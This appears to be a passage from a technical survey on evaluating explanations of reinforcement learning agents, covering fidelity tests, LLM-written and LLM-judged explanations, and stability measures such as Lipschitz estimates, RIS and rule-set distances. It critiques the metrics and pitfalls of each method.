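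Attackers can use the same information. In their survey, Cheng and colleagues report that attacking an agent at only 10% of time steps can substantially reduce its reward, and that attacks guided by more faithful explainers do more damage. The evidence comes from the StateMask paper, which they co-wrote. In *xSRL*, Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) carried out a similar attack on an agent that steers past obstacles towards a goal. Their explanation is a graph of groups of states, with each group labelled with its expected reward and risk. They forced harmful actions in the groups with the highest risk, and at an attack rate of 50% the agent's safety fell by about 72%. Comparing this with the same number of attacks in randomly chosen states would show how much of the damage came from the choice of states.

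### Retraining from the critical steps

If an explainer finds the critical steps in an episode, a developer should be able to use them to improve the agent. EDGE's developers took episodes the agent had lost, tried random actions at the critical steps, and stored any action that turned a loss into a win. The agent looked up these actions when it met the same states again. StateMask's developers instead reset the environment to critical states and resumed training from there.

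The second approach can overfit, because the agent practises in only a narrow set of situations. RICE, a 2024 method that Cheng and colleagues also describe, therefore mixes the critical states with the normal starting states. Its developers compared explainers by how much the agent improved after retraining.

This is a good test of whether an explanation is useful to a developer, but a poor test of fidelity. The robot's fork is critical even if the robot always turns the right way, but then retraining it there would teach it almost nothing. An explainer that picked less important moments where the robot often makes mistakes would improve the robot more. The result also depends on the training algorithm and the length of retraining. Even random restarts might help, because the agent sees more varied situations, so they are a necessary comparison here too.

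### Predicted and observed rewards

CrystalBox explains an action by predicting the return from each component of the reward. For video streaming, the components are picture quality, changes in quality, and stalling. Write Q_c(s, a) for the expected return from component c after action a in state s, and Q̂_c(s, a) for the prediction. The error is

FD_c = ‖Q_c − Q̂_c‖,

where the bars denote the square root of the summed squared differences over the tested states and actions. A lower value means higher fidelity.

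Nobody knows the true Q_c, because it depends on future network conditions. Patel and colleagues therefore ran the agent on recorded network conditions that they had kept out of training, and added up the rewards it received. They did this for the agent's own choices and for alternatives, where they forced a different first action and then let the agent continue. They tested alternatives because answering a question such as "why medium and not high?" requires accurate forecasts for both actions.

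CrystalBox was tested on a streaming agent and on one that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. For every reward component, it had lower errors than two methods that estimate the future by sampling from past network conditions. It also took under 10 milliseconds, compared with 50 to 250 for sampling.

An observed return is one sample of the possible returns, so even a perfect forecast of the expected return has an error. Suppose a video stalls in 10% of cases, and the reward is −10 when it stalls and 0 otherwise. The correct forecast is −1. Its squared error is 81 when the video stalls and 1 when it doesn't, for an average of 9. Always predicting 0 gives an average of 10, only slightly worse, and a lower error in 90% of cases. A plot of typical errors would therefore make the forecast that ignores stalling look better.

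This is a realistic concern for streaming, where most connections are good and stalls are rare. Patel and colleagues partly address it by separately testing whether each method could warn of large drops in performance. CrystalBox detected most long stalls with few false alarms, while the sampling methods detected none. The sampling methods were better at detecting large changes in picture quality, but raised more false alarms.

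A more basic objection is that an accurate forecast of rewards may not give the agent's reason for acting. Suppose the delivery robot estimates that delivering will earn 9 from parcels and −1 from battery penalties. The total of 8 exceeds the 5 it would get from recharging, so it delivers. If the true battery penalty is −6, delivering is worth only 3. A forecaster trained on outcomes would predict 3, which would make the robot's choice look inexplicable. The robot's mistaken estimate of −1 explains the choice but would score badly against observed rewards. The test therefore measures fidelity to the consequences of the agent's behaviour, which can differ from fidelity to its computation.

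Shefin and colleagues compare their graph with the agent using action match, which is how often the two agree. For expected reward and risk, they use a normalised root mean squared error, which divides the typical error by a measure of the values' scale. They ran each agent for about 2,000 steps and averaged the results over five graphs. SAC is the original agent, and the last three rows are agents with different safety methods.

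| Agent | Action match ↑ | Risk error ↓ | Reward error ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 63.4% | 44.5% | 30.4% |
| SAC under attack | 42.8% | 43.1% | 39.2% |
| AdvExRL | 34.3% | 33.2% | 32.6% |
| RRL-MF | 31.7% | 48.4% | 27.4% |
| SQRL | 32.4% | 62.8% | 25.6% |

The introduction to *xSRL* reports a risk estimation error below 33.5%, but the error is that low for only one of the five agents. For the three agents with safety methods, the graph predicts about a third of the actions, which is weak support for using it to anticipate what those agents will do next.

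The ranking of the explanations also depends on the measure. SQRL's graph has the lowest reward error but the highest risk error, so averaging the two would hide the error that matters most for safety. For AdvExRL and RRL-MF, which switch between a task policy and a safety policy, Shefin and colleagues also measured how often the graph indicated the correct policy. RRL-MF's graph did so 94.7% of the time, but the task policy took most of the actions, so a graph that always indicated the task policy might have scored nearly as well.

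The errors in *xSRL* and CrystalBox also measure different things. Shefin and colleagues compare the graph's values with values produced by the agent's policy, whereas Patel and colleagues compare forecasts with rewards the agent later received. If the same learned estimator supplied both sets of values in *xSRL*, a low error would show that grouping the states lost little information, but not that the risk estimates were right.

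### Counterfactual states

The simplest test of a counterfactual is to run the agent on the changed state s′ and check its action. Validity is the share of counterfactuals that pass:

validity = (1/n) × Σ 1[π(s′) ≠ π(s)].

If the user asked about a specific alternative action a′, the condition should be π(s′) = a′. An explainer can guarantee 100% validity by discarding every failure, so an evaluator should also report coverage, the share of states for which the explainer produced a counterfactual.

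The change should also be small. Work on classifiers usually measures proximity, the distance between the two sets of features, and sparsity, which depends on how many features changed. These measures make sense for a loan application, where "your income would have to be 2,000 higher" describes a modest change. But an agent has to act to move between states, so even a small difference in features can take a long time to bring about.

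Feature distance can misrepresent how many actions separate two states. If the delivery robot is next to a wall, a point half a metre away on the other side has almost the same coordinates, but reaching it may take 40 steps. If the robot turns on the spot, nearly every pixel of its camera image changes after one action. Feature distance also can't distinguish a distant state from an impossible one, such as a position inside the wall.

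A better measure is reachability, the number of actions needed to get from one state to the other. The software library EARL, from *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026), includes RACCER, a method that searches for counterfactuals with a short path. RACCER also favors paths that the agent would be likely to take and that lead reliably to the same state despite randomness in the environment.

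Gajcin and colleagues tested three versions of RACCER on an agent that moves bikes between five stations in a simulated hire scheme. One version searches a tree of possible action sequences, Advance runs an evolutionary search over future actions, and Rewind runs one over alternative pasts. They compared these with GANterfactual-RL, a neural network trained on recorded states to turn a state where the agent takes one action into a realistic-looking state where it takes another. The comparison used 100 states in which the choice of action mattered a lot.

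| Method | Proximity ↑ | Sparsity ↓ | Plausible states ↑ | Seconds per explanation ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 0.567 | 0.688 | 82% | Under 0.001 |
| RACCER, tree search | 0.557 | 0.311 | 100% | 191 |
| RACCER-Advance | 0.567 | 0.570 | 100% | 35 |
| RACCER-Rewind | 0.560 | 0.593 | 100% | 71 |

The proximity scores are almost identical, yet 18% of GANterfactual-RL's states broke basic rules, such as the rule that a station can't hold more bicycles than its capacity. Proximity is a weak guide here because it didn't show that some states were impossible. The paper is also inconsistent about which method scored better on proximity, with RACCER slightly ahead in the text but GANterfactual-RL best in the table.

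Plausibility is only a partial substitute for reachability, because a state could respect every station's capacity and still contain more bicycles than the scheme owns. The comparison also leaves out the number of actions needed to reach each counterfactual, which is the measure that motivated RACCER.

All four methods had 99% coverage, but the test was lenient. Each action specifies a source station, a destination and a number of bicycles, and Gajcin and colleagues accepted any change to the action. Moving six bicycles instead of five would count, although few users would find that contrast informative.

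Reachability can conflict with the preference for paths the agent would take. An agent that always chooses the same action in a given state would never act differently there. Rewind's counterfactual may therefore describe a past that only another agent could have had. That past can still help an operator decide whether to override the agent.

Unreachable states can also be useful. An engineer might want to know how the robot would respond if a faulty sensor reported a 5% battery when the true figure was 80%. No sequence of ordinary actions leads to that state, but the fault is possible, and a test that rejects every unreachable state would exclude it.

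### Turning text into rules

A sentence such as "the robot recharges when its battery is low" is hard to test because "low" has no exact value. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, deal with this by building explanations that a program can convert into rules. A language model only translates the user's question into a database query. The rest works as follows:

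1. Divide each feature into levels, such as low, medium and high.
2. Collect the recorded states in which the agent took a particular action, and sort them into clusters of similar states.
3. Drop the rarest states in each cluster and keep the levels that all the others share. A template turns these into text, such as "signal strength is low and tilt is high".
4. Treat each condition as a rule, weighted by how often the agent took that action when the condition held. The action with the most weight wins.
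5. Compare the rules' actions with the agent's, then let the rules act in the environment and measure the return.

Terra and colleagues had tried three language models for writing the explanations, but the models left out information and misdescribed some of the data.

In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill, rules with five levels per feature matched 91.6% of the agent's actions and completed the task in some episodes. In CartPole, rules with two levels matched 73.2% but earned only 17.4% of the highest return. Agreement and return also diverged in a simulation of mobile-phone antennas:

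| | Matches agent | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with two levels | 70.4% | 0.544 |
| Rules with six levels | 80.2% | 0.505 |
| Agent | – | 0.554 |

The two-level rules would be the better replacement for the agent, and the six-level rules the better description of it.

These agreement rates are probably too high for new episodes, because Terra and colleagues built and tested the rules on the same recorded data. The program also uses exact thresholds for "low" and "high", and when no condition fits, it calculates distances to pick the nearest one. People who read only the text don't have the thresholds and can't calculate the distances, so the rates are better seen as an upper limit on how well the text itself predicts the agent.

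### Checking each claim against the agent

Free-form text is harder to convert into rules. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* instead proposes FAX, a method in which a language model splits its draft explanation into separate claims and tests them. To test the claim that an agent crafted a stone pickaxe to gather iron, for example, the model can remove the iron from the state and run the agent again. It can run up to three such tests per claim. It then keeps the claims that pass, removes or rewrites those that fail, and omits or qualifies the rest.

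The benchmark uses three agents that play Crafter, a survival game, with different rewards: one seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. For each of 41 questions, a judge model reads the explanation and writes five predictions, each pairing a change to the state with the action the agent should then take. The score is the share of predictions that come true when the agent runs.

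| Explanation | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Same process without checking | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Raw output of explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |

Fluency is almost useless as a guide to faithfulness here. When a model reconsidered its draft without running the agent, the score stayed at 0.18, while FAX scored 0.40 in the same comparison. The difference is 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28), which is good evidence that running the agent helps.

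The absolute scores are less reliable. FAX scored 0.46 in one evaluation, 0.40 in another and only 0.28 with a smaller judge model, though it remained ahead of the other methods. Each explanation's test is also generated from the explanation itself, so one that makes a few simple claims may be tested on easier questions than one that describes a broad strategy. Testing all explanations on the same set of states would remove this advantage.

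FAX also benefits from a test that resembles its own method, since both edit states and run the agent. If the final text reports what happened after an edit, the judge could propose the same edit and get an easy point. In a separate evaluation on classifiers, the researchers gave copied edits less weight, but the Crafter score is simply the share of correct predictions. They also didn't compare FAX with a method that used the same number of agent runs without directing them at particular claims.

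FAX's check can reject a true claim because it counts a claim as refuted if removing the supposedly critical feature leaves the action unchanged. Suppose the robot recharges if its battery is low or if it has no parcel, and both conditions hold. Removing either one alone would not change the action, so FAX would refute both reasons. The benchmark also checks only the next action after each edit, although ten of its 41 questions ask about the agent's plans. Testing a claim that the agent will gather iron, build a tool and then look for diamonds requires a longer run.

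The evaluation on classifiers shows that prior knowledge can be mistaken for fidelity. A language model that never queried the classifiers scored 0.74, where chance is 0.5, and FAX scored 0.70. The data concerned familiar subjects such as diabetes, so the model could often guess what a sensible classifier would do. The researchers then retrained each classifier without its most important feature. FAX scored 0.71 on the new classifiers, while the language model without access to them fell to 0.60 according to the paper's table, or 0.68 according to its text.

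### Human and model judges

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) asked experts to score explanations written by language models. The models received a state from CartPole or LunarLander, the agent's action, a description of the game, and attributions from integrated gradients. The experts scored each explanation from 0 to 2 for soundness and from 0 to 2 for fidelity. Soundness depends on whether the text describes the action's effects correctly and connects them to the agent's goal. Fidelity depends on whether the text mentions the features with the highest attributions.

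With plain prompting in LunarLander, GPT-4o averaged 1.02 for fidelity and LLaMA 3.1 8B averaged 0.48. Repeated criticism and revision raised GPT-4o to 1.69, and training on 500 examples per game raised LLaMA to 1.81. OpenAI's o1-preview scored the maximum of 2.00 with neither revision nor training. All of these models are now well behind the best, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, but the problems with the scoring remain.

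The study measures fidelity to the attributions, so a text can get full marks for repeating an error in them. A text scores higher for soundness if it makes the action look sensible, even when the agent has made a mistake and an accurate explanation may have to state that the action doesn't serve the goal. An unsound explanation automatically gets 0 for fidelity, so the two scores aren't independent.

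To reduce the need for experts, Belouadah and colleagues had three language models score the LunarLander explanations and took the majority vote, which matched the experts on 76.3% of soundness scores and 72.2% of fidelity scores. However, the experts had given most explanations a 2, so always answering 2 would have matched 74.7% and 70.7%.

Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and counts large disagreements more heavily, was 0.63 for soundness and 0.61 for fidelity. A judge that always answered 2 would get 0, so the models did distinguish good explanations from bad ones to some extent. (The paper's abstract gives 0.77, which is higher than either figure in its results.)

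The models were worst at borderline cases. They correctly identified only 1 of the 12 explanations that the experts had scored 1 for soundness, and 3 of the 20 scored 1 for fidelity. Some errors came from wording, as when a model treated "assists rightward movement" as a contradiction of "increases rightward movement". In other cases, the models overlooked vague statements because a few others were correct and fluent. The models found 66% of the unsound explanations, and 80% after the researchers added more examples with deliberate mistakes. They may therefore be useful for rejecting obviously bad explanations, but they can't replace a test that runs the agent.

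BXRL (2026) concerns explanations of behaviours, which are patterns across many decisions. Such explanations have not yet been evaluated. Suppose an explanation attributes the delivery robot's habit of keeping to the left of corridors to the position of the chargers. An evaluator would first need to measure the habit, for example as the average distance from the left wall over many episodes. The evaluator could then test the explanation by moving the chargers and measuring again, although a robot that had memorised their old positions might keep to the left even if the explanation were true.

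## Measuring whether an explanation changes when it should not

A stability test compares explanations with each other, rather than with the agent as a fidelity test does. Suppose the delivery robot recharges at 25% battery and an explainer attributes the choice to the battery. If the explainer attributes the same choice at 24.9% to the missing parcel, an engineer has reason to doubt at least one of the explanations. Researchers use "stability" for several such comparisons, and their results aren't interchangeable.

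### What changes and what stays the same

| What changes | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| The state, slightly | Whether the explanation still applies to a nearby state |
| The explainer's data or random seed | How much of the explanation is due to chance in the explainer |
| The agent, through retraining or altered weights | Whether a conclusion about one agent carries over to another |
| The state, from one step of an episode to the next | Whether a viewer can follow the explanation while the agent acts |

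A plain gradient involves no random step, so it is always the same for a given agent and state, but it may vary sharply between neighbouring states. A single surrogate tree covers all states, but refitting it to new episodes may produce a very different tree.

The "consistency" criterion in the 1995 rule-extraction criteria compares explanations across retrained agents. Zhou mentions only "different training sessions", but El Mekkaoui and colleagues make clear that it is the network that is retrained. The comparison suits someone who wants to learn about a task from extracted rules, because a rule that appears after one training run in five is probably an accident of that run. It doesn't suit an engineer inspecting the one robot in service, because if four retrained robots behave differently from that one, their explanations should differ too.

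Whether an explanation should change when a model's weights are altered depends on how much they are altered. Qing and colleagues describe robustness tests that perturb the agent's parameters, and a stable explanation should barely change under them. Adebayo and colleagues replace the weights with random ones, and a saliency map fails their check if it barely changes.

Successive states need separate treatment because they can differ in ways that matter. When the robot picks up a parcel, the reasons for its next action may change, and if they do, the explanation should change too. It is more suspicious if the explanation changes while the robot is halfway down an empty corridor.

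### Nearby states

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the measure on which most later ones build. Write e(x) for the list of attribution scores in state x. Their local Lipschitz estimate is

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

where the maximum is over all states x′ within a distance ε of x. It gives the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the state, so a low value means a stable explanation. The name comes from Lipschitz continuity, a condition that limits how fast a function can change. The usual condition applies to all pairs of points, but Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola restrict theirs to a neighbourhood because nobody expects very different inputs to have similar explanations.

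One study tested LIME, SHAP and several gradient-based methods on classifiers. In one example, a photograph of a dog and an altered version looked almost identical, and the network classified them the same way, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but their saliency maps were very different. Overall, the methods that query the model with altered inputs were less stable than those that use gradients.

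Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, replaced absolute changes with relative ones, because different explainers produce scores of very different sizes. Relative input stability (RIS) is

RIS(x) = max ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / max(‖(x − x′) / x‖, ε_min),

where the divisions inside the bars are done feature by feature, and ε_min is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Despite its name, RIS measures instability, so lower is better.

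Suppose a state with two features changes from (1, 2) to (1.01, 2), and the attributions change from (0.50, 0.01) to (0.51, 0.02). The first feature changes by 1%, so the denominator of RIS is 0.01. The first attribution changes by 2% and the second by 100%, which gives a numerator of √(0.02² + 1²), or just over 1.

| | Both attributions | First attribution only |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz ratio | 1.4 | 1 |
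| RIS | 100 | 2 |

Almost all of the RIS of 100 comes from a feature that hardly matters before or after the change. A person reading the explanation would conclude both times that the first feature dominates. An evaluator can avoid this by leaving out features whose attributions are below a stated threshold, or by dividing the size of the whole change by the size of the whole explanation. The second option gives a change of 0.0141/0.5001, or 2.8%, and a ratio of 2.8 instead of 100.

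The denominator causes a similar problem. In Cart Pole, an upright pole has an angle close to zero. A change from 0.001 to 0.011 radians is an increase of 1,000%, so the same change in the attributions gives an RIS of only 0.1. If a feature is exactly zero, like the robot's parcel feature when the robot carries nothing, the formula is undefined unless the evaluator adds a rule for that case.

### Neighbourhood, maximum and scale

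Small random changes make sense for a battery level but not for a feature that can only be 0 or 1. For such data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare each example with other test examples within distance ε. This suits agents because every neighbour is a state the agent has visited. Many neighbours will be the steps just before and after, so the result will partly reflect stability within an episode. The method can be misleading for camera images, because a single turn of the robot puts two images far apart, and the ratio may then be low even if the explanation has changed completely.

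The type of perturbation also affects what a stability test shows. According to *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), Pawlicki tested SHAP by shuffling feature values, replacing them with the median and adding Gaussian noise. Shuffling and median replacement can change an input substantially, so a large change in the explanation after either of them doesn't show that the explanation is unstable under small changes to the input.

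Taking the maximum makes the score depend on how thoroughly the evaluator searches. If 2% of a state's neighbours have a very different explanation, a random sample of 50 neighbours has a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 200 has a 98% chance. Agarwal and colleagues used 50 perturbations per input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used an optimiser to search for the worst neighbour and allowed it 200 runs of the explainer, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. LIME and SHAP still tended to do worse, even though the shorter search was less likely to find their worst neighbours, which strengthens the finding.

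Dai and colleagues use an average instead. They add noise to an input several times and take the mean L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences) between the original explanation and the new ones. They don't divide by the size of the change in the input, so their figure also depends directly on the amount of noise. The average describes what a user will typically see and the maximum shows the worst case, so both are worth reporting.

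None of these measures has a natural threshold for "stable". Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write that no single value is ideal and use their measure only to compare methods. Even those comparisons can depend on how the inputs are scaled. Recording the battery as a percentage instead of a fraction makes the same change in charge 100 times larger, so the Lipschitz ratio for that change is 100 times smaller if the attributions stay the same. RIS isn't affected by the size of the unit, but it is affected by where the scale has its zero, so the same temperature gives different values in Celsius and kelvin.

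Randomness in the explainer can also change an explanation. LIME, for example, fits its linear model to random samples, so it can give two different explanations of the same state. If a rerun shifts an attribution by 0.01, a neighbour 0.001 away will produce a Lipschitz ratio of about 10, even if the change in state had no effect. An evaluator should therefore rerun the explainer on an unchanged state first.

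### Rerunning the explainer

Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics*, generated ten explanations for each case and measured their similarity in two ways. Their measure of stability by subset considers only which features each explanation ranks in its top k:

stability by subset = 1 − [(1/d) Σ sᵢ²] / [(k/d)(1 − k/d)].

Here d is the number of features, and sᵢ² is the sample variance, across the explanations, of a variable that is 1 when feature i is in the top k and 0 when it isn't. If every explanation has the same top k features, all the variances are zero and the score is 1. If the explainer selects features at random, the expected score is 0.

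A more common measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of features two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose an explainer runs ten times on one Cart Pole state and selects two of the four features each time. Five runs select the pole's angle and the pole's speed, and the other five select the pole's angle and the cart's position. Two runs that select the same pair have a Jaccard index of 1, and two that select different pairs have an index of 1/3.

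| | This explainer | Random choice of two features |
|---|---|---|
| Stability by subset | 0.44 | 0 |
| Average Jaccard index | 0.63 | 0.39 |

The Jaccard index of 0.63 is partly due to chance, because with so few features even random choices overlap a good deal. With hundreds of features, the chance level would be close to zero, so Jaccard scores from small and large environments aren't comparable.

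To calculate stability by weight, Velmurugan and colleagues divide the variance of each feature's weight across the explanations by the absolute value of its mean, average the results over features, and subtract that average from 1. This measure is flawed because variance is in squared units, so the result depends on the scale of the weights. If every weight has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the stability is 0.98. Multiplying all the weights by 100 changes the stability to −1, although the explanations are just as similar as before. Using the standard deviation instead of the variance would remove this dependence, but weights with means close to zero would still cause problems.

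Velmurugan and colleagues applied both measures to LIME and SHAP, using models that predict how a business process will end, such as whether a hospital patient will return to the emergency room. SHAP was much more stable than LIME, probably largely because the models were ensembles of trees, for which SHAP values can be calculated without random sampling. An explainer with no random step gets a perfect score on reruns whether or not its explanations are right.

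For surrogate trees and rules, the evaluator has to vary the data. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) does this by bootstrapping (drawing new training sets from the original one with replacement). It extracts an explanation from each set and uses the Jaccard index to compare the features in those explanations. It also describes semantic stability, the probability that two models learned from different training sets make the same prediction. Semantic stability averages over pairs, so it doesn't tend to fall as the evaluator adds runs, unlike the consistency score of Schaaf and colleagues.

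When the data come from an agent, it is better to sample whole episodes than single states, because states within an episode aren't independent. Keeping the agent fixed prevents differences between networks from being mistaken for instability in the extraction method.

Two rule sets can both have high fidelity and still contain different rules. *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models* (2018) varied the settings of a rule learner and kept every rule set whose fidelity score was within 1% of the best. With one way of selecting features, between 50% and 79% of the rules matched exactly on average, and with another, between 48% and 90% did. The rule sets had more rules in common for classes where their fidelity was higher.

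These percentages are hard to interpret as a measure of stability. Two rules that differ in one condition out of five count as a complete mismatch, so the measure penalizes long rules. It also ignores the order of the rules, which can determine the prediction. Suppose that under one list, a robot recharges if its battery is below 30%, and otherwise delivers if it has a parcel. A second list has the same two rules in the opposite order. All the rules match, but when the robot has a parcel and its battery is at 20%, it recharges under the first list and delivers under the second.

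### Trees that look different but act the same

The reverse can also happen. Suppose the robot delivers if it has a parcel and at least 30% battery, and otherwise recharges. One tree tests the battery first:

- Battery below 30%: recharge.
- Battery at least 30% and no parcel: recharge.
- Battery at least 30% and a parcel: deliver.

Another tests for the parcel first:

- No parcel: recharge.
- A parcel and battery below 30%: recharge.
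- A parcel and battery at least 30%: deliver.

The trees start with different questions and have different paths, but they choose the same action in every possible state. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) gives a fast way to check this. The method takes every pair of paths, one from each tree, that end in different actions, and checks whether any state could satisfy the conditions on both. All four such pairs here contain a contradiction, such as a battery that is both below 30% and at least 30%, so the trees are equivalent. The number of pairs is at most the product of the two trees' leaf counts, so the check is practical even for fairly large trees.

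*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) instead reduces each tree to a simplified logical formula. Equivalent trees give the same formula, even if they use different features. A third tree might first test the distance to the charger, then repeat the battery and parcel tests in both branches. The distance would not appear in the formula, because it never affects the action.

Equivalence is a strict yes-or-no test. A tree that splits at 30% battery and one that splits at 30.2% aren't equivalent, though they will rarely disagree. For most purposes, the share of visited states in which two trees choose different actions is more useful. Structure still matters, because someone who reads a tree that starts with the battery may conclude that battery level matters most to the robot's decisions, while someone who reads an equivalent tree that starts with the parcel may conclude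 the same of the parcel. If reruns keep producing equivalent trees with different first questions, readers shouldn't infer anything from which question comes first.

### Rules extracted during training

Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, measure both kinds of difference. Inductive logic programming searches for logical rules that account for a set of examples. The researchers define readable conditions, such as "there is a requested shelf to the north at distance 1", and record the agent's states and actions. A program called ILASP then looks for the shortest set of rules that reproduces them.

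They compute four measures from the rules:

- The activation rate of an action is the share of the steps in which the agent took that action where the rules also imply it.
- Feature coverage is the share of all the conditions in the rules that use a given feature.
- Syntactic distance is 1 minus the Jaccard index of the two sets of conditions that lead to an action, averaged over actions.
- Semantic distance is 1 minus the Jaccard index of the actions that two rule sets imply in the same state, averaged over states.

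Suppose one rule set has the robot recharge if the battery is below 30% or there is no parcel, and another has it recharge if the battery is below 30% or the charger is within five metres. The two sets share one of three distinct conditions, so their syntactic distance for recharging is 0.67. In a state where the first set implies only recharging and the second implies both recharging and delivering, their semantic distance is 0.5.

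The activation rate and feature coverage don't measure stability. The activation rate is close to per-action agreement but doesn't penalize false alarms, so a rule that always implied "move forward" would have an activation rate of 100% for that action. Feature coverage counts how often a feature appears in the rules, but a feature that appears in three rules that almost never apply may matter less than a feature in a single rule that applies all the time.

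Veronese and colleagues extracted rules at many points during training in three environments. In one of them, Intersection, a car crosses a junction by slowing down, speeding up or keeping its speed. The rules captured slowing down and speeding up well, but did worse on keeping speed, which the car does in many situations. Most of the rules' conditions concerned the distance to other vehicles and whether any were crossing. The rules stayed syntactically far from the final ones for most of training, while the semantic distance fell more steadily. This suggests that the rules' wording kept changing after their effect had largely settled.

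In RWARE, two robots fetch requested shelves in a simulated warehouse. The overall activation rate rose from around 8% to almost 30%, mostly because the rules for loading a shelf improved. The syntactic distance between the two robots' rules hardly fell, but the semantic distance decreased for every action except turning right. When the researchers tested the same rules in larger warehouses, the loading rules still matched the robots well, but the movement rules did worse. The activation rate fell most when the researchers randomly changed the values in conditions about what a robot was carrying or where the requested shelves were, and least when they changed the values in conditions about the other robot's position.

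In Simple Adversary, two agents try to keep a third away from a target. The two defenders' rules were almost as semantically distant from each other as from the adversary's. Veronese and colleagues think the defenders divided the work, each covering a different landmark. In this environment and in RWARE, the distances kept changing after the return had levelled off, which the researchers take as a sign that the policies were still changing.

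That is useful to look for, since return alone can't detect it, but the experiments don't establish it. The researchers compared different agents and different stages of training, but didn't report the distance between the rules ILASP learns from two fresh sets of recordings of the same agent. If that distance were 0.4, a distance of 0.5 between two stages of training would be weak evidence that the agent had changed. The low activation rate in RWARE makes this a concern, because rules that miss most of what a robot does can differ for reasons that have little to do with the robot. The 30% rate is also hard to interpret, because the paper defines the overall rate as the sum of the rates for the separate actions, which could exceed 100%.

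An evaluator could make the missing comparison with little work by extracting rules several times from one agent and subtracting the average distance between those rule sets from the distance between agents, or at least reporting both distances. Comparing the agents' own actions in the same states would also show how much of a semantic distance comes from differences in the agents' behavior.

### Constant explanations and action boundaries

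The main objection to stability as a goal is that a useless explanation can be perfectly stable. Suppose an explainer gives the battery a score of 1 and everything else 0, whatever the state or agent. These scores reveal nothing about the agent, but the explainer's Lipschitz ratio and RIS are both 0, the best possible values, and its explanations are identical across reruns and retrained agents.

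Real explainers can go partway in this direction. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad's Lipschitz constant is at most G/(2σ), where G is the largest gradient of the model and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With G = 4, the limit is 20 for σ = 0.1 and 2 for σ = 1. A user can make the limit as low as they like by adding noise, but the explanation of the robot's choice at 25% battery then becomes an average over nearly all battery levels. SmoothGrad was the most stable method by two of the three measures in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, probably because of this averaging.

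A constant explanation can still be correct. The agent in the masking example has a score of 3a − 2b + 0.5c, so the gradient is (3, −2, 0.5) in every state, which correctly describes how the score responds to each feature. A fidelity test can distinguish this explanation from the useless explainer's, but a stability test can't.

The objection also applies to states near a boundary between actions. The robot delivers at 30.1% battery and recharges at 29.9%. A faithful explanation might be that the battery is sufficient in the first case and too low in the second. Penalising this change would reward an explainer for omitting the battery threshold that determines the robot's action.

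Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also ask whether an explanation should be stable when the model isn't, and answer that it depends on the purpose. A developer debugging a model needs to see every influence on its output, including erratic ones. Someone who wants to understand the phenomenon the model has learned about may want an explanation that is even more stable than the model. For a deployed agent, the developer's need seems more important. If a robot's choices depend on flickering pixels in its camera image, a stable explanation would hide that fault.

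One way to avoid penalising justified changes in an explanation is to compare only states in which the agent takes the same action. Agarwal and colleagues include this condition in RIS, while Xiong and colleagues omit it from the version used for XRL-Bench's stability scores. The condition excludes the clearest cases of justified change, but some remain. For example, a robot may recharge in one state because its battery is low and in a neighbouring state because it has just delivered its parcel. Agarwal and colleagues show something similar in a small network, where slightly altered inputs kept their predicted class but their internal representations resembled those of the other class. For continuous actions, the evaluator must also decide how close two actions have to be to count as the same.

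Another option is to change only unimportant features. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* quotes a definition that requires minimal change in the explanation after "minor variations in unimportant features". This avoids most boundary cases, but the evaluator has to know which features are unimportant. The test would be circular if that information came from the explainer being tested.

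Agarwal and colleagues' own solution is to divide by the change in the model's behaviour. Relative output stability keeps the numerator of RIS but replaces the denominator with ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, where h is the model's output before it picks a class (for an agent, this could be the Q-values). Relative representation stability instead uses the relative change in a hidden layer, which requires access to the network. If the attributions change by 100%, as in the earlier example, the output score is 2 when the Q-values change by 0.5 and 1,000 when they change by only 0.001. A large change in the explanation is therefore acceptable if the agent's output also changes a lot.

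This handles boundaries better than a same-action rule, but the score, like PGI, depends on the scale of the rewards. The Q-values can also barely change across a boundary even though the action changes. At 30.1% battery, delivering might be worth 5.01 and recharging 5.00, and at 29.9% the other way round. An explanation that rightly changes there would still get a bad score. For agents that always take the best action, it would make more sense to exclude such pairs of states and report them separately.

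None of these replies deals with the constant explanation. If the explanation never changes, the numerator is zero whatever the denominator is and whichever states the evaluator compares. An evaluator could require the explanation to change between states where the agent's output changes a lot, but this test would wrongly fail the gradient of the linear agent and would pass random scores. It is safer to compare stability only among explainers that have already clearly beaten a random ranking on a fidelity test.

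## Estimating comprehensibility from the explanation itself

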